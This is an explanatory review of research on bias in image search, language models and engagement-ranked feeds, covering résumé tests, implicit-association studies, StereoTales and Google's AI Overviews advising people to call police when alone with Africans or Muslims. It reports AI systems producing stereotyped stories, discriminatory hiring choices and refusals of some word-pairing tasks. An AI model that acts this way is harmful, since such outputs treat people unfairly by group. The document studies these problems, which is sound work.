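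The researchers also report that the age gap is widest in high-status, well-paid occupations, but the correlations are only about 0.1, so status explains very little of the variation in the gap across occupations.

The same stereotype appeared when the researchers tested ChatGPT in June 2024, using GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now several generations old. They asked it to write résumés for 54 occupations, using women's and men's names that another team had matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age in an earlier test of hiring bias. Across 34,560 résumés, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less relevant experience.

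They then had the model score each résumé from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's. That adds up to 1.2 points over 30 years, which could matter if an employer interviews only the top-scoring applicants. But young women scored higher than young men. The model had written the résumés itself, so the test doesn't show how it would treat real applicants.

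Outside researchers mostly praised the work in reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025). One noted that the study doesn't identify what causes the bias, and that both the census data and the participants came from the United States. Marian Blanco Ruiz, a lecturer in advertising, said that the tools used to measure bias can also be biased. Her claim that the model rated women as less competent than men goes too far, given how well the young women did.

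### Is it the search engine or the web?

None of the studies above compared Google's top results with all the pictures it could have shown, so they can't show how much of the bias comes from the search engine and how much from photographers, bloggers and picture agencies. Guilbeault and colleagues wrote in 2024 that images "amplify" gender bias, meaning that pictures contain more of it than text or the workforce does, not that Google's ranking adds to the bias in the pictures it draws on. They thought part of the cause was what people put on their blogs and which pictures they buy.

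Their later data give some support to this view. On a seven-step age scale, women appeared 0.37 steps younger than men in Google Images but 0.71 steps younger in pictures from Wikipedia articles, which volunteers had chosen without using Google's ranking. The two sets cover different categories of people, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no reason to think that Google's ranking created the gap.

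Comparing search engines suggests that ranking does matter. Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, sent the same English queries to four engines from the same three places in March 2021. For "person", Google returned about as many women as men, Bing and the Russian engine Yandex returned mostly men, and the Chinese engine Baidu returned mostly women. If the results only reflected the web, they should have been more alike. The companies must be collecting or ranking pictures differently, and each could presumably have done it another way.

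Kay and colleagues found that people rated image results higher when the pictures fitted the stereotype for a job, which is one reason why ranking might favour stereotypes. A company that adjusts its ranking until users are satisfied would end up with stereotyped pictures, even if none of its engineers wanted them. This explanation is plausible, though the ratings came from an experiment and not from Google's records.

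Google could also distort results by using personal profiles to show women and men different things. For *Search Engine Gender Bias*, Wijnhoven and van Haren (2021) had 102 volunteers search for "job openings near me" and "how to become involved in politics" on Google and on DuckDuckGo, which does not build profiles of its users. On Google, the political results leaned towards powerful positions, more so for women than for men. The job results leaned towards stereotypically female work for both, but more strongly for women. The researchers concluded that Google's profiling does not reinforce gender stereotypes. The political results support this better than the job results do, and the sample, recruited through two students' Facebook pages and WhatsApp groups, is too small and unusual to settle the question.

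It is hard to tell how much search engines have improved. Google's even split for "person" in 2021 may be progress, but when Ulloa and colleagues searched for "intelligent person", about 70% of the faces were men, and they concluded that Google's corrections were superficial. They also cite a study of occupations that found no improvement five years after the one by Kay and colleagues. The age study came out in October 2025, but its main set of Google pictures dates from August 2020, so it mostly tests Google as it was then. A better check would use new searches, preferably ones that people really make. *Perceptions in Pixels* points out that researchers have mostly audited image search with queries they picked themselves, such as the names of occupations.

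### More men where women are less equal

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, examined whether Google's image results vary with gender inequality in the searcher's country. They searched for "person" because many languages have separate words for a male and a female doctor but only one for a person. In August 2021, a research assistant ran the search in the main language of each of 37 countries, using a virtual private network to make the computer appear to be there, and counted the men and women in the first 100 pictures. Another assistant did the same for 52 countries that November.

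Vlasceanu and Amodio compared the counts with the Global Gender Gap Index, a World Economic Forum score that covers work, education, health and politics. More unequal countries tended to have more men in their results. A country one standard deviation more unequal than average tended to have a share of men about half a standard deviation above average (β = 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second). Inequality statistically accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the differences between countries. The link remained when the researchers allowed for the proportion of women in each population.

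Women are about half the population almost everywhere, so image results that are 90% men, as in Hungary and Turkey, don't mirror the population. The results follow women's standing in society rather than their numbers, but only loosely. In Belgium, about 70% of the people pictured were women.

The correlation also doesn't show what causes the pattern. People in unequal countries may publish more pictures of men, or think of a man when they write the word "person". But countries that score well on the index also tend to be richer, and may have more varied websites and photo libraries for Google to draw on. Countries that share a language share many web pages, so the 52 countries are fewer than 52 independent pieces of evidence. The results were also unstable. Among the 30 countries in both rounds, the correlation between August's figures and November's was only 0.60. Even if inequality does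 shape the pictures, that doesn't mean the pictures make any country more unequal.

### Do the pictures change what people think?

Vlasceanu and Amodio studied this last question in the laboratory. They showed 130 Americans mock Google image results for four occupations that few people know, including peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). For each occupation, the pictures contained either 90% men, like the results for "person" in Hungary and Turkey, or equal numbers of men and women, as in Iceland and Finland. Participants then saw photographs of a man and a woman and chose which one to hire. They picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after seeing the balanced pictures than after the mostly male ones.

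Nearly all of this difference seems to have come from the balanced pictures. Before seeing any pictures, participants assumed that a man was more likely to do these jobs. The mostly male pictures left that assumption roughly unchanged, while the balanced ones reversed it. In a second experiment, with 137 people, mostly male pictures strengthened the assumption, but mostly female pictures shifted people's views about three times as far in the other direction. The results fit better with the idea that skewed pictures help maintain a stereotype than with the idea that they create one.

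The effects are unlikely to be as large outside the laboratory, for several reasons. Participants knew almost nothing about perukers, so they had little information besides the pictures. They chose between two photographs immediately after seeing those pictures, with no qualifications or interviews to consider and no consequences for their choice. The researchers had also asked them about the gender of each occupation before and after they saw the pictures, which may have revealed the study's purpose. The 90% figure came from searches for "person", not for any job. Vlasceanu and Amodio describe their work as a proof of concept. They point out that people see search results repeatedly in daily life, so the effect could build up, though it could also fade as people meet real doctors and engineers.

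Experiments with familiar occupations have found smaller effects. In the study by Kay and colleagues, image results determined on average 7% of a person's later estimate of the share of women in a job, according to Labroots' *Google image search results can shift gender bias*. Someone who believed that 40% of the people in an occupation were women and then saw pictures with 10% women would lower their estimate to about 38%. Sean Munson, one of the researchers, said the effect held "at least in the short term".

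Guilbeault and colleagues had 423 Americans look up occupations in Google Images or Google News, or, in a control group, unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men, from 0 (no association) to 1 (the strongest possible). Searching for images raised the average rating by 0.06, while reading news text made no detectable difference. The image group also showed slightly more gender bias than the control group on a test of unconscious associations, and still did three days later. The researchers call this result only suggestive because psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is.

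In a similar experiment on age in the 2025 study, 459 people completed the task. The researchers preregistered the experiment, which means they recorded their plan before collecting data. One group searched Google Images for a picture of someone in each occupation, uploaded it and estimated the average age of people who do that job. A control group searched for unrelated things before making its estimates. In the first group, people who uploaded a picture of a woman gave an age 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded one of a man for the same occupation.

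Image search seems to have widened, by roughly two-fifths, an age gap that people already perceived. People in the control group, who saw no pictures of workers, gave ages 2.15 years lower for occupations they associated with women than for those they associated with men. Among the people who searched for pictures, the gap was 0.84 years wider. The two-fifths estimate is approximate because it compares the pictures one group chose with the beliefs the other group held. One scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain took 5.46 years to be the amount by which Google widens the gap, but that figure may partly reflect what participants already believed, because they chose their own pictures. Somebody who thinks of dancers as young may be more likely to choose a young woman.

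### Does search make popular sites more popular?

An older worry is about which websites people find. If a search engine puts pages with many links at the top, more people will discover those pages and link to them, which will keep them at the top. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* (2005) calls this the entrenchment problem and proposes adding some randomness to the rankings to give new pages a chance. It cites a simulation by Junghoo Cho and Sourashis Roy in which a good new page took more than 60 times as long to become widely known when people relied heavily on such a search engine as when they only followed links. At that rate, a page that would have become well known in a month would take over five years.

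Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) tested this fear against real traffic in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*. They began with two predictions of how visits to a site should grow with *k*, the number of links pointing to it. The first was that if people only followed links, traffic would be proportional to *k*, so a site with twice as many links would get about twice as many visits.

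The prediction for search combines two measurements. In a large sample of the web, a page's place in a ranking of all pages improved roughly in proportion to *k* to the power 1.1. In the records of the search engine AltaVista, the chance of a click fell further down the list, in proportion to a result's place to the power −1.6. Together, these make traffic proportional to *k* to the power 1.1 × 1.6, or about 1.8. Links would then affect traffic far more than they would without search.

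The researchers tested both predictions on 28,164 sites, using link counts from Yahoo and traffic data from users of a toolbar made by the web-traffic company Alexa. Across much of the range, traffic grew as the number of links, *k*, to the power 0.8, more slowly than either prediction.

| | Power of *k* | Traffic of a site with ten times as many links |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if people only follow links | 1 | 10 times as much |
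| Prediction if people search and popularity sets the ranking | 1.8 | About 63 times as much |
| Observed | 0.8 | About 6 times as much |

Their explanation is that most searches are about something specific, so a page competes only with other pages that match the query. A person who looks up a rare knitting stitch gets pages about that stitch, not the most popular sites on the web.

Suppose a query matches one page in every 100,000, and that popular pages are no more likely to match than obscure ones. On average, only one of the 100,000 most popular pages on the web will match. That page will usually appear at or near the top of the results, whether it is the 10th most popular or the 90,000th. All 100,000 therefore have about the same chance of a click, and popularity makes a difference only for pages less popular than these. For a broad query that matches one page in ten, only the ten most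 popular pages have about the same chance. When Fortunato and colleagues simulated millions of searches with a realistic mix of broad and narrow queries, the simulated traffic closely followed the observed traffic.

This answers the simple version of the fear well, but it has limits. The traffic figures include visits from links and bookmarks as well as searches, and Alexa's users may not have been typical. The world without search engines was only a model. The researchers mention that the result could also arise because people don't bother to link to pages that are already easy to find. The web was also still far from equal, since a site with ten times as many links got about six times the traffic.

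*You are how (and where) you search?*, a later study of browsing in Germany and Switzerland, found that the top five results receive around 90% of clicks. This doesn't refute Fortunato and colleagues, because the 2001 AltaVista pattern they built into their model implies almost exactly the same share for a page of ten results. Traffic can be concentrated within each search and still be spread widely across the web if different searches have different top results.

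The 2006 result depends on the assumption that popular pages are no more likely than others to match a query, which is doubtful today. A site such as Wikipedia or Amazon has a page for almost everything, including rare knitting stitches, so it can compete in a huge number of narrow searches. AI-written answers above the links may also leave fewer clicks for other sites. The result supports the view that search can help small, specialised sites, but it doesn't establish that search still does so now that a few very large sites cover nearly every subject.

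## Do language models repeat the attitudes in the text they learned from?

An image search engine can only pick from existing pictures, but a language model writes new text, so it could in principle learn English from sexist books and still write fair-minded sentences. Whether it does depends on what it picks up while learning to predict words, and on what its makers do about that in post-training. Researchers have tested this in several ways, with mixed results.

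### How associations get into a model

To predict the next word, a model needs to learn which words tend to occur together. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) gives the example of "cause" and "restore". Both words are neutral in themselves, but people write about causing damage or illness and about restoring health or peace. A model can therefore predict more accurately by assigning a higher probability to unpleasant words after "cause".

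Words for groups of people work the same way. Suppose the news stories in a model's training data mention a certain minority mostly in connection with crime. The model will learn to predict words about crime near that minority's name, even if every story is accurate and none describes the minority's members as dangerous.

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Training gives similar embeddings to words that occur in similar surroundings, because similar numbers lead to similar predictions. Researchers treat each embedding as an arrow and measure how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If "nurse" has a cosine of 0.6 with "she" and 0.4 with "he" (the numbers are invented), its gender score is 0.2 towards women. Guilbeault and colleagues used a version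 of this method to score occupations in Google News.

The early studies used programs that produced only embeddings. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that embeddings trained on Google News completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". A year later Aylin Caliskan and colleagues compared embeddings with people more systematically, using words from psychology, mostly from the Implicit Association Test. That test measures how quickly people sort words and faces. Many people are faster when, for example, men's names share a key with words about careers than when men's names share a key with words about family. Caliskan's team looked for ten such associations in embeddings and found all of them, according to *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025).

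Caliskan's team also compared the gender associations of 50 occupations in the embeddings with the share of women who worked in them, and found a correlation of about 0.9. The embeddings therefore ranked the jobs from most male to most female almost as US labour statistics do. The correlation doesn't show whether the embeddings mirrored or amplified the differences between jobs, because they measure association in cosines, which can't be compared directly with percentages of workers.

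In 2018, Nikhil Garg and colleagues applied the method to the past by training separate embeddings on American texts from each decade of the 20th century. As women entered an occupation, its name moved closer to words for women. The adjectives closest to words for women and for men also resembled those people had chosen in old surveys about gender stereotypes. These studies are good evidence that a program that only learns from text will absorb the attitudes in it. But none of the programs could hold a conversation or had been through post-training.

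### Models that pass direct tests

By 2024 the leading chatbots rarely wrote anything openly prejudiced. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests and found little or no bias. One test asks questions that can't be answered from the information provided, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, hadn't worked hard enough to keep a job. GPT-4 correctly replied 98% of the time that there wasn't enough information.

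The researchers then tested the model less directly, by giving it two labels, such as "boy" and "girl", and a shuffled list of words, and asking it to write one of the labels next to each word. To calculate a score, they took the share of each label's words that fit the stereotype, added the two shares, and subtracted 1. In one run, GPT-4 used "girl" seven times, five of them for humanities subjects, and "boy" seven times, five for sciences, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. The maximum is 1, and 0 means no lean either way. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, Bai and colleagues found a bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. Larger models tended to score higher.

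Their most striking result is hard to interpret because "black" and "white" are also names of colours, and appear in phrases such as "black mood" and "white wedding". When GPT-4 had to choose between the two words, it wrote "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. The bias was smaller when the researchers used African names instead, and Asian and Hispanic names showed none. Apsel and Jones suspect that "dark" and "light" cause a similar problem. Some of what looks like racism in the test may therefore come from other uses of the words, though the results for African names suggest that not all of it does.

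The associations also showed up in decisions. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It was more likely to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. In another test, a one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same conversation, so its first answer may have influenced its second. The gap was also smaller when the researchers asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, compared with 100% for the humanities.

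Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones ran the word test on 15 of the stereotypes, with and without this step. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, and for Llama, they told the model to think step by step.

| Model | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
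| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the bias of the OpenAI and Claude models by more than two thirds and made almost no difference to the other two. It also didn't weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the unpleasant connotation of "cause". The most likely explanation is that reasoning gives some models a chance to recognise a stereotype and apply what they learned about stereotypes in post-training. But Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found that reasoning did not significantly reduce their bias. Models with stronger associations also made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

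### Does a fair answer take more effort?

Lee and Lai measured how much reasoning a model does before it answers. They told five reasoning models to put men's names under "career" and women's names under "family", gave them a name such as Steve, and counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in their reasoning. Then they reversed the instruction, so that men's names went under "family" and women's under "career". They did this for ten pairs of categories, including flowers and insects, young and old people, and Black and White Americans.

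OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53% more tokens when the instruction went against the usual association. The difference was significant in nine of the ten tests, with effect sizes from 0.53 to 1.26. An effect size of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart, which psychologists consider large. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern in eight tests, with effect sizes from 0.12 to 0.72, and two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, showed it in most. In the tests on race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the instruction matched the stereotype.

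The instructions in the experiment determined the right answer, so the models had no opportunity to treat anybody unfairly. All five also needed more processing to pair flowers with unpleasant words, which suggests that any unfamiliar pairing is harder for them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the models look fair on the surface but are prejudiced underneath. Lee and Lai think the extra processing could make a model reason less well about people who don't fit a stereotype, but they didn't test this.

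The refusals may matter more in practice. Almost all of them came in the tests that paired Black and White Americans' names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Both companies had trained their models to avoid offensive material, but 85% of o3-mini's refusals were of requests to go against the stereotype by linking Black names with pleasant words and White names with unpleasant ones. Of Claude's refusals, 84% were of requests to follow the stereotype.

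### Stories by 23 models

People ask chatbots to write more often than they ask them to sort names into categories. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as a high income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. Combining 79 traits with 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model in each language. Other models then recorded what else each story revealed about the character, including age, religion and occupation.

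The researchers looked for traits that appeared together unusually often. If, in another invented example, 4% of all characters were Jewish but 12% of the rich ones were, the pair would have a "lift" of 3 (12 divided by 4). The researchers kept the 1,580 pairs that had a lift of at least 2 and were statistically significant. They then asked 247 people in the UK whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted a pair as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

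Every model produced harmful pairs, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. All 23 gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts disproportionately often, and 12 did the same with Jewish characters and finance. The 23 included Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 99.7% on the test with the unanswerable questions. All of them now have successors, but more capable models did no better than weaker ones, so there is little reason to expect that greater capability alone has solved the problem.

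The study is strong evidence that current post-training methods leave many associations in place, including some, such as the link between Jewish characters and banking, that only become visible across thousands of stories. But lift compares a model's stories only with its other stories. Most administrative assistants are women, so a model that writes them as women may be mirroring the workforce. The British raters called this pair harmful, but that is a judgement about what stories should be like. Showing whether the models exaggerate would require comparing their stories with census figures.

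A quarter of the harmful pairs appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the models share so many stereotypes because they learned from much of the same text and went through similar post-training, but they couldn't inspect the training data.

### Alone with a stranger

In August 2026 many people saw a possible example of such associations. A Reddit user noticed that AI Overviews, the answers that Google's language model writes above the search results, varied greatly depending on whom people said they were alone with. For the Futurism article *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) repeated the searches. When they typed "I'm alone with an African", the answer included advice to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. It also included the caveat that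 being alone with another person is only a concern if you feel threatened. A search about an Indian brought similar advice.

Other people compared the answers about different groups. According to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), a query about a Pakistani also produced the warning, while the answer about a Brit suggested offering tea and remarking on the weather. Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, got a warning about a Muslim but not about a Christian or Hindu. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* described screenshots of markedly different answers about an Israeli and a Muslim. In France, the contrast was between a Frenchman and an Algerian, according to the headline of Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026).

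Google told Futurism that the results "aren't what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It did not say, as it had in 2004, that it was merely reflecting the web. It also said that the inconsistent warnings had affected more than one group, and that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. Shopifreaks reports that searches about nationalities began to bring neutral answers after Futurism contacted Google, but a search about someone from Virginia Beach still produced the warning. The fix may also have been incomplete for ethnic groups. In October, *С белорусом — отдыхать, с аварцем — искать полицию* (2026), from Life.ru, a Russian outlet with state funding, reported that Google's answers suggested having a pleasant time with a Belarusian but finding the police when with an Avar, a member of a mostly Muslim people from the Caucasus.

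Google's explanation accounts for the warnings, but if "alone" had been the only trigger, the example with the Brit should have produced a warning too, instead of tea. An obvious guess is that the model had learned to associate some nationalities and religions with danger, and that this made the difference. Nobody outside Google has shown this, and the Virginia Beach example doesn't fit the guess very well.

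Chance may also have played a part. Mitra, who studies search engines, says that answers probably vary with the time, the place and the user, and that Google may pick at random among several answers the model could give. If the warning had appeared half the time for every group, someone who searched once for each of two groups would have had a one in four chance of seeing a warning only for the first, and people share screenshots of differences like that.

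Most of the contrasts went in the same direction, which is hard to explain by chance. But the people who drew them had often already heard about the problem and knew what to look for. A better test would choose the groups in advance and run each search several hundred times from different places.

### Hiring tests that favour women and Black candidates

Recent language models often favor women and non-White candidates when they screen job applications, the opposite of what one would expect if they simply repeated old attitudes. Researchers test this with pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's name, a method economists have long used to detect discrimination by employers.

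*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports such a test of 14 models, with over 24,000 pairs of applications for each. An OpenAI model from 2023 favoured White candidates by 2.12 percentage points, one from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap. Every model released since 2024 favoured Black candidates by at most 3 points or treated the two groups alike. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but the models released since 2024 favoured women or neither gender.

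David Rozado reached a similar conclusion about gender in 2025. He tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all the models favoured women, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026).

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the bias models show when screening job candidates depends heavily on the details of the test. With short, simple prompts that included a warning against discrimination, leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet treated everyone nearly equally. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The same models now favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%, even though the warning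 was still in the prompt. The models explained their decisions with neutral-sounding reasons that didn't mention race or gender. Removing names may not prevent this bias, because the models also reacted to a candidate's membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college.

Not every study found this. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o ranked women higher on average, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked men higher. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* also describes a study in which ChatGPT repeated the masculine language of some job advertisements when it assessed candidates. In the ChatGPT résumé test by Guilbeault and colleagues, young women scored higher than young men, but women's scores rose less with age. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the choice of test can matter about as much as the bias it is meant to measure.

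Differences between tests probably also explain why GPT-4 could steer Black candidates towards secretarial work in the study by Bai and colleagues while similar models favoured them in hiring audits. Bai's team made the model assign one job to each of two people, with no information about who was better qualified. In the audits, the model judges whether one candidate deserves an interview. That is much closer to what an employer would ask, and companies are likely to have trained their models not to discriminate in that situation. Even so, an employer who asks a chatbot how to divide tasks between two new recruits is giving it a problem similar to the one in Bai's test.

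### How post-training can reverse a gap

Post-training usually rewards some answers and discourages others. This can counteract what the model learned from its training text without erasing it, and the correction may be too weak or too strong.

A simple model describes a yes-or-no decision by its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Suppose that old associations lower a woman's log-odds of an interview by 0.1, and that post-training raises them by 0.4. Her log-odds are then 0.3 higher than those of an otherwise identical man. If his chance of an interview is 50%, hers is about 57%. If his chance is 98%, hers is about 98.5%, a difference a tester would hardly notice.

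This may be one reason Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps when they told the models to be selective. It can't be the only one, since descriptions of a company's culture also had an effect.

The evidence that post-training caused the reversal in hiring is mostly circumstantial. The gaps changed direction as companies put more work into post-training, but the models' size and training text also changed. The results on reasoning also support this explanation, because reasoning reduced bias about social groups without affecting other associations. So does another result from Le Jeune and colleagues, who had the 23 models rate the harmfulness of the same pairs the British participants had rated. The models rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than people did, but those about age, religion, income and immigration as less harmful. Researchers and companies have given gender far more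 attention, and post-training aimed only at gender stereotypes would produce this pattern.

If this is right, it counts against the claim that learning from data must reinforce existing inequalities, because a company can change the direction of a gap, sometimes without meaning to. It also weakens the companies' claim to be neutral, because a company cannot easily say that a preference for women reflects the web when the company's own training produced it.

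### Political answers

Post-training seems to affect political answers as well. In 2023 Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to US opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models that had only learned to predict text answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's post-trained models answered most like liberals with more education and higher incomes. None of the models represented people over 65 well.

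In a study published in 2024, Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots, and most scored left of centre. Five models without post-training did not, but he considered that comparison inconclusive because they often answered incoherently. He also showed that a modest amount of extra training on politically slanted text could move a model to the left or right.

Questionnaires like these are crude because they limit a model to fixed answers, and other researchers have found that models give different answers when they can reply freely. The results are also a few years old, and companies have retrained their models many times since. Still, the results show that the political views a chatbot expresses can differ from those in the text it learned from.

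It is less clear whether a lean to the left challenges the status quo. It probably does on many questions, if the status quo means existing law or average opinion. But educated people with high incomes are already better off than most, and a chatbot that shares their views gives those views a larger audience.

### Whose attitudes are in the text?

Web text comes disproportionately from people with the time, education and inclination to publish. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues pointed out that the builders of GPT-2, an early language model, had collected its training text from pages linked on Reddit. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that at most 15% were women. A model that copied such text perfectly would reproduce its writers' attitudes, which may differ from the public's.

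StereoTales suggests that language models don't repeat American stereotypes in every language, even though English makes up a large part of most models' training data. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. In French, Italian and Dutch, they shared a different set of stereotypes, some about immigration. They linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages tied to developing countries.

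The size of a language's training data didn't predict how many harmful pairs appeared in it. The models seem to pick up the prejudices common among people who write in each language. Minority groups among a language's speakers usually fared worse in that language than in others. An Arabic speaker and a French speaker using the same chatbot may therefore get stereotypes about different groups.

This also means a company can't check its model in English and assume the results hold in other languages. The British raters, about 90% of whom were White, may have missed stereotypes that an Indian or Ukrainian reader would notice, so Le Jeune and colleagues regard their counts as a minimum. They had no stories in Swahili, Thai, Indonesian or any Indigenous language.

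## Do clicks show what people want?

Feeds and advertising systems learn mostly from clicks, replies and pauses while scrolling. Companies treat these as signs of what people want, so they consider a feed better if it gets more clicks. But people also click on things they later regret, and when they act quickly they may favour people like themselves without meaning to. A system that learns from this behaviour could preserve habits its users don't endorse.

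### Why companies rank by behaviour

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from a person's behaviour, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. Social media feeds rely mainly on revealed preferences. For example, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that Twitter's feed in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

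Platforms rank posts by predicted clicks partly because there are too many posts for anyone to read. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* estimates that Twitter's users publish about 400 million posts a day, while each of them reads only a few hundred. The company sells advertising, so it wants to keep people entertained and on the site, but a program needs a more specific measure to decide which posts to show first, such as how likely a user is to click on each one.

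Behaviour also has advantages as evidence. Everybody who uses a feed supplies it without extra effort, whereas few people answer surveys, and those who do may describe the person they would like to be. If somebody asks for more foreign news and then skips every article about it, the skipping is informative. But a click can have many causes. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) write in *The Inversion Problem* that a recommender "predicts clicks but hopes to identify preferences".

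### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills the bowl, concluding that the guest loves chips. But the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

Their mathematical model divides each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability *p*, the item appeals to it and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. While still interested, the reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item, and its interest continues after each item with probability *q*. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth *W*.

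A visit therefore has two phases. For an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items, the reflective self is interested and gains *v* − *W* from each. Then it would like to leave, but it can't until the impulsive self comes across an item that doesn't appeal to it. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the two phases gives:

Items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

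Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self can foresee all this, so the user doesn't visit at all if the net benefit would be negative. The table shows invented cases in which *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| As tempting as the user will put up with | 0.90 | 0.91 | 20 | 0 |
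| More interesting, but no more tempting | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The company can count items but can't observe the benefit. A rise from 10 items to 20 could mean that the benefit has doubled or that it has fallen to zero. If the company keeps making the feed more tempting because visits keep getting longer, it will end up in the third row. While the net benefit is above zero, the user keeps coming and a higher *p* lengthens the visit, so visits are longest at the point where the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point the user quits "cold turkey", and the company doesn't know why, because it had seen engagement rise steadily.

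Kleinberg and his co-authors assume a company that cares only about its users' welfare but still goes wrong because it mistakes their behaviour for their preferences. They don't think all tempting content is bad. A post that appeals to the impulsive self may also be more enjoyable for the reflective self, in which case engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. With some content, a platform can safely give people more of what they consume.

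The model shows that more use can mean less satisfaction, but not how often this happens. It also assumes that the reflective self has the real preferences, but somebody who means to read about economics and watches football instead may simply like football. Because the reflective self can always stay away, nobody in the model is worse off on average for visiting, though they miss out on a better feed. Real people may judge their own weaknesses less accurately, so they could end up worse off.

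### Prejudice in quick choices

Wasting an evening on videos doesn't by itself keep one social group ahead of another, but *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) links impulsive behaviour to prejudice. Psychologists have found that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than considered ones. If that is right, an algorithm trained on quick behaviour should pick up more bias than one trained on slow behaviour, even when both learn from the same kind of people.

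The researchers first tested this with films. They asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a list, each recommended by a stranger. They randomly assigned the strangers' names, which suggested their race and gender, so the films couldn't explain any pattern. Half the participants were rushed. They had five minutes, were told this was not much time, and watched a clock count down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty. Unrushed participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group. Among rushed participants, the gap was 3.1 points.

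Agan and her co-authors then trained one program on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same people. The program trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, compared with about one place higher for the program trained on unrushed choices.

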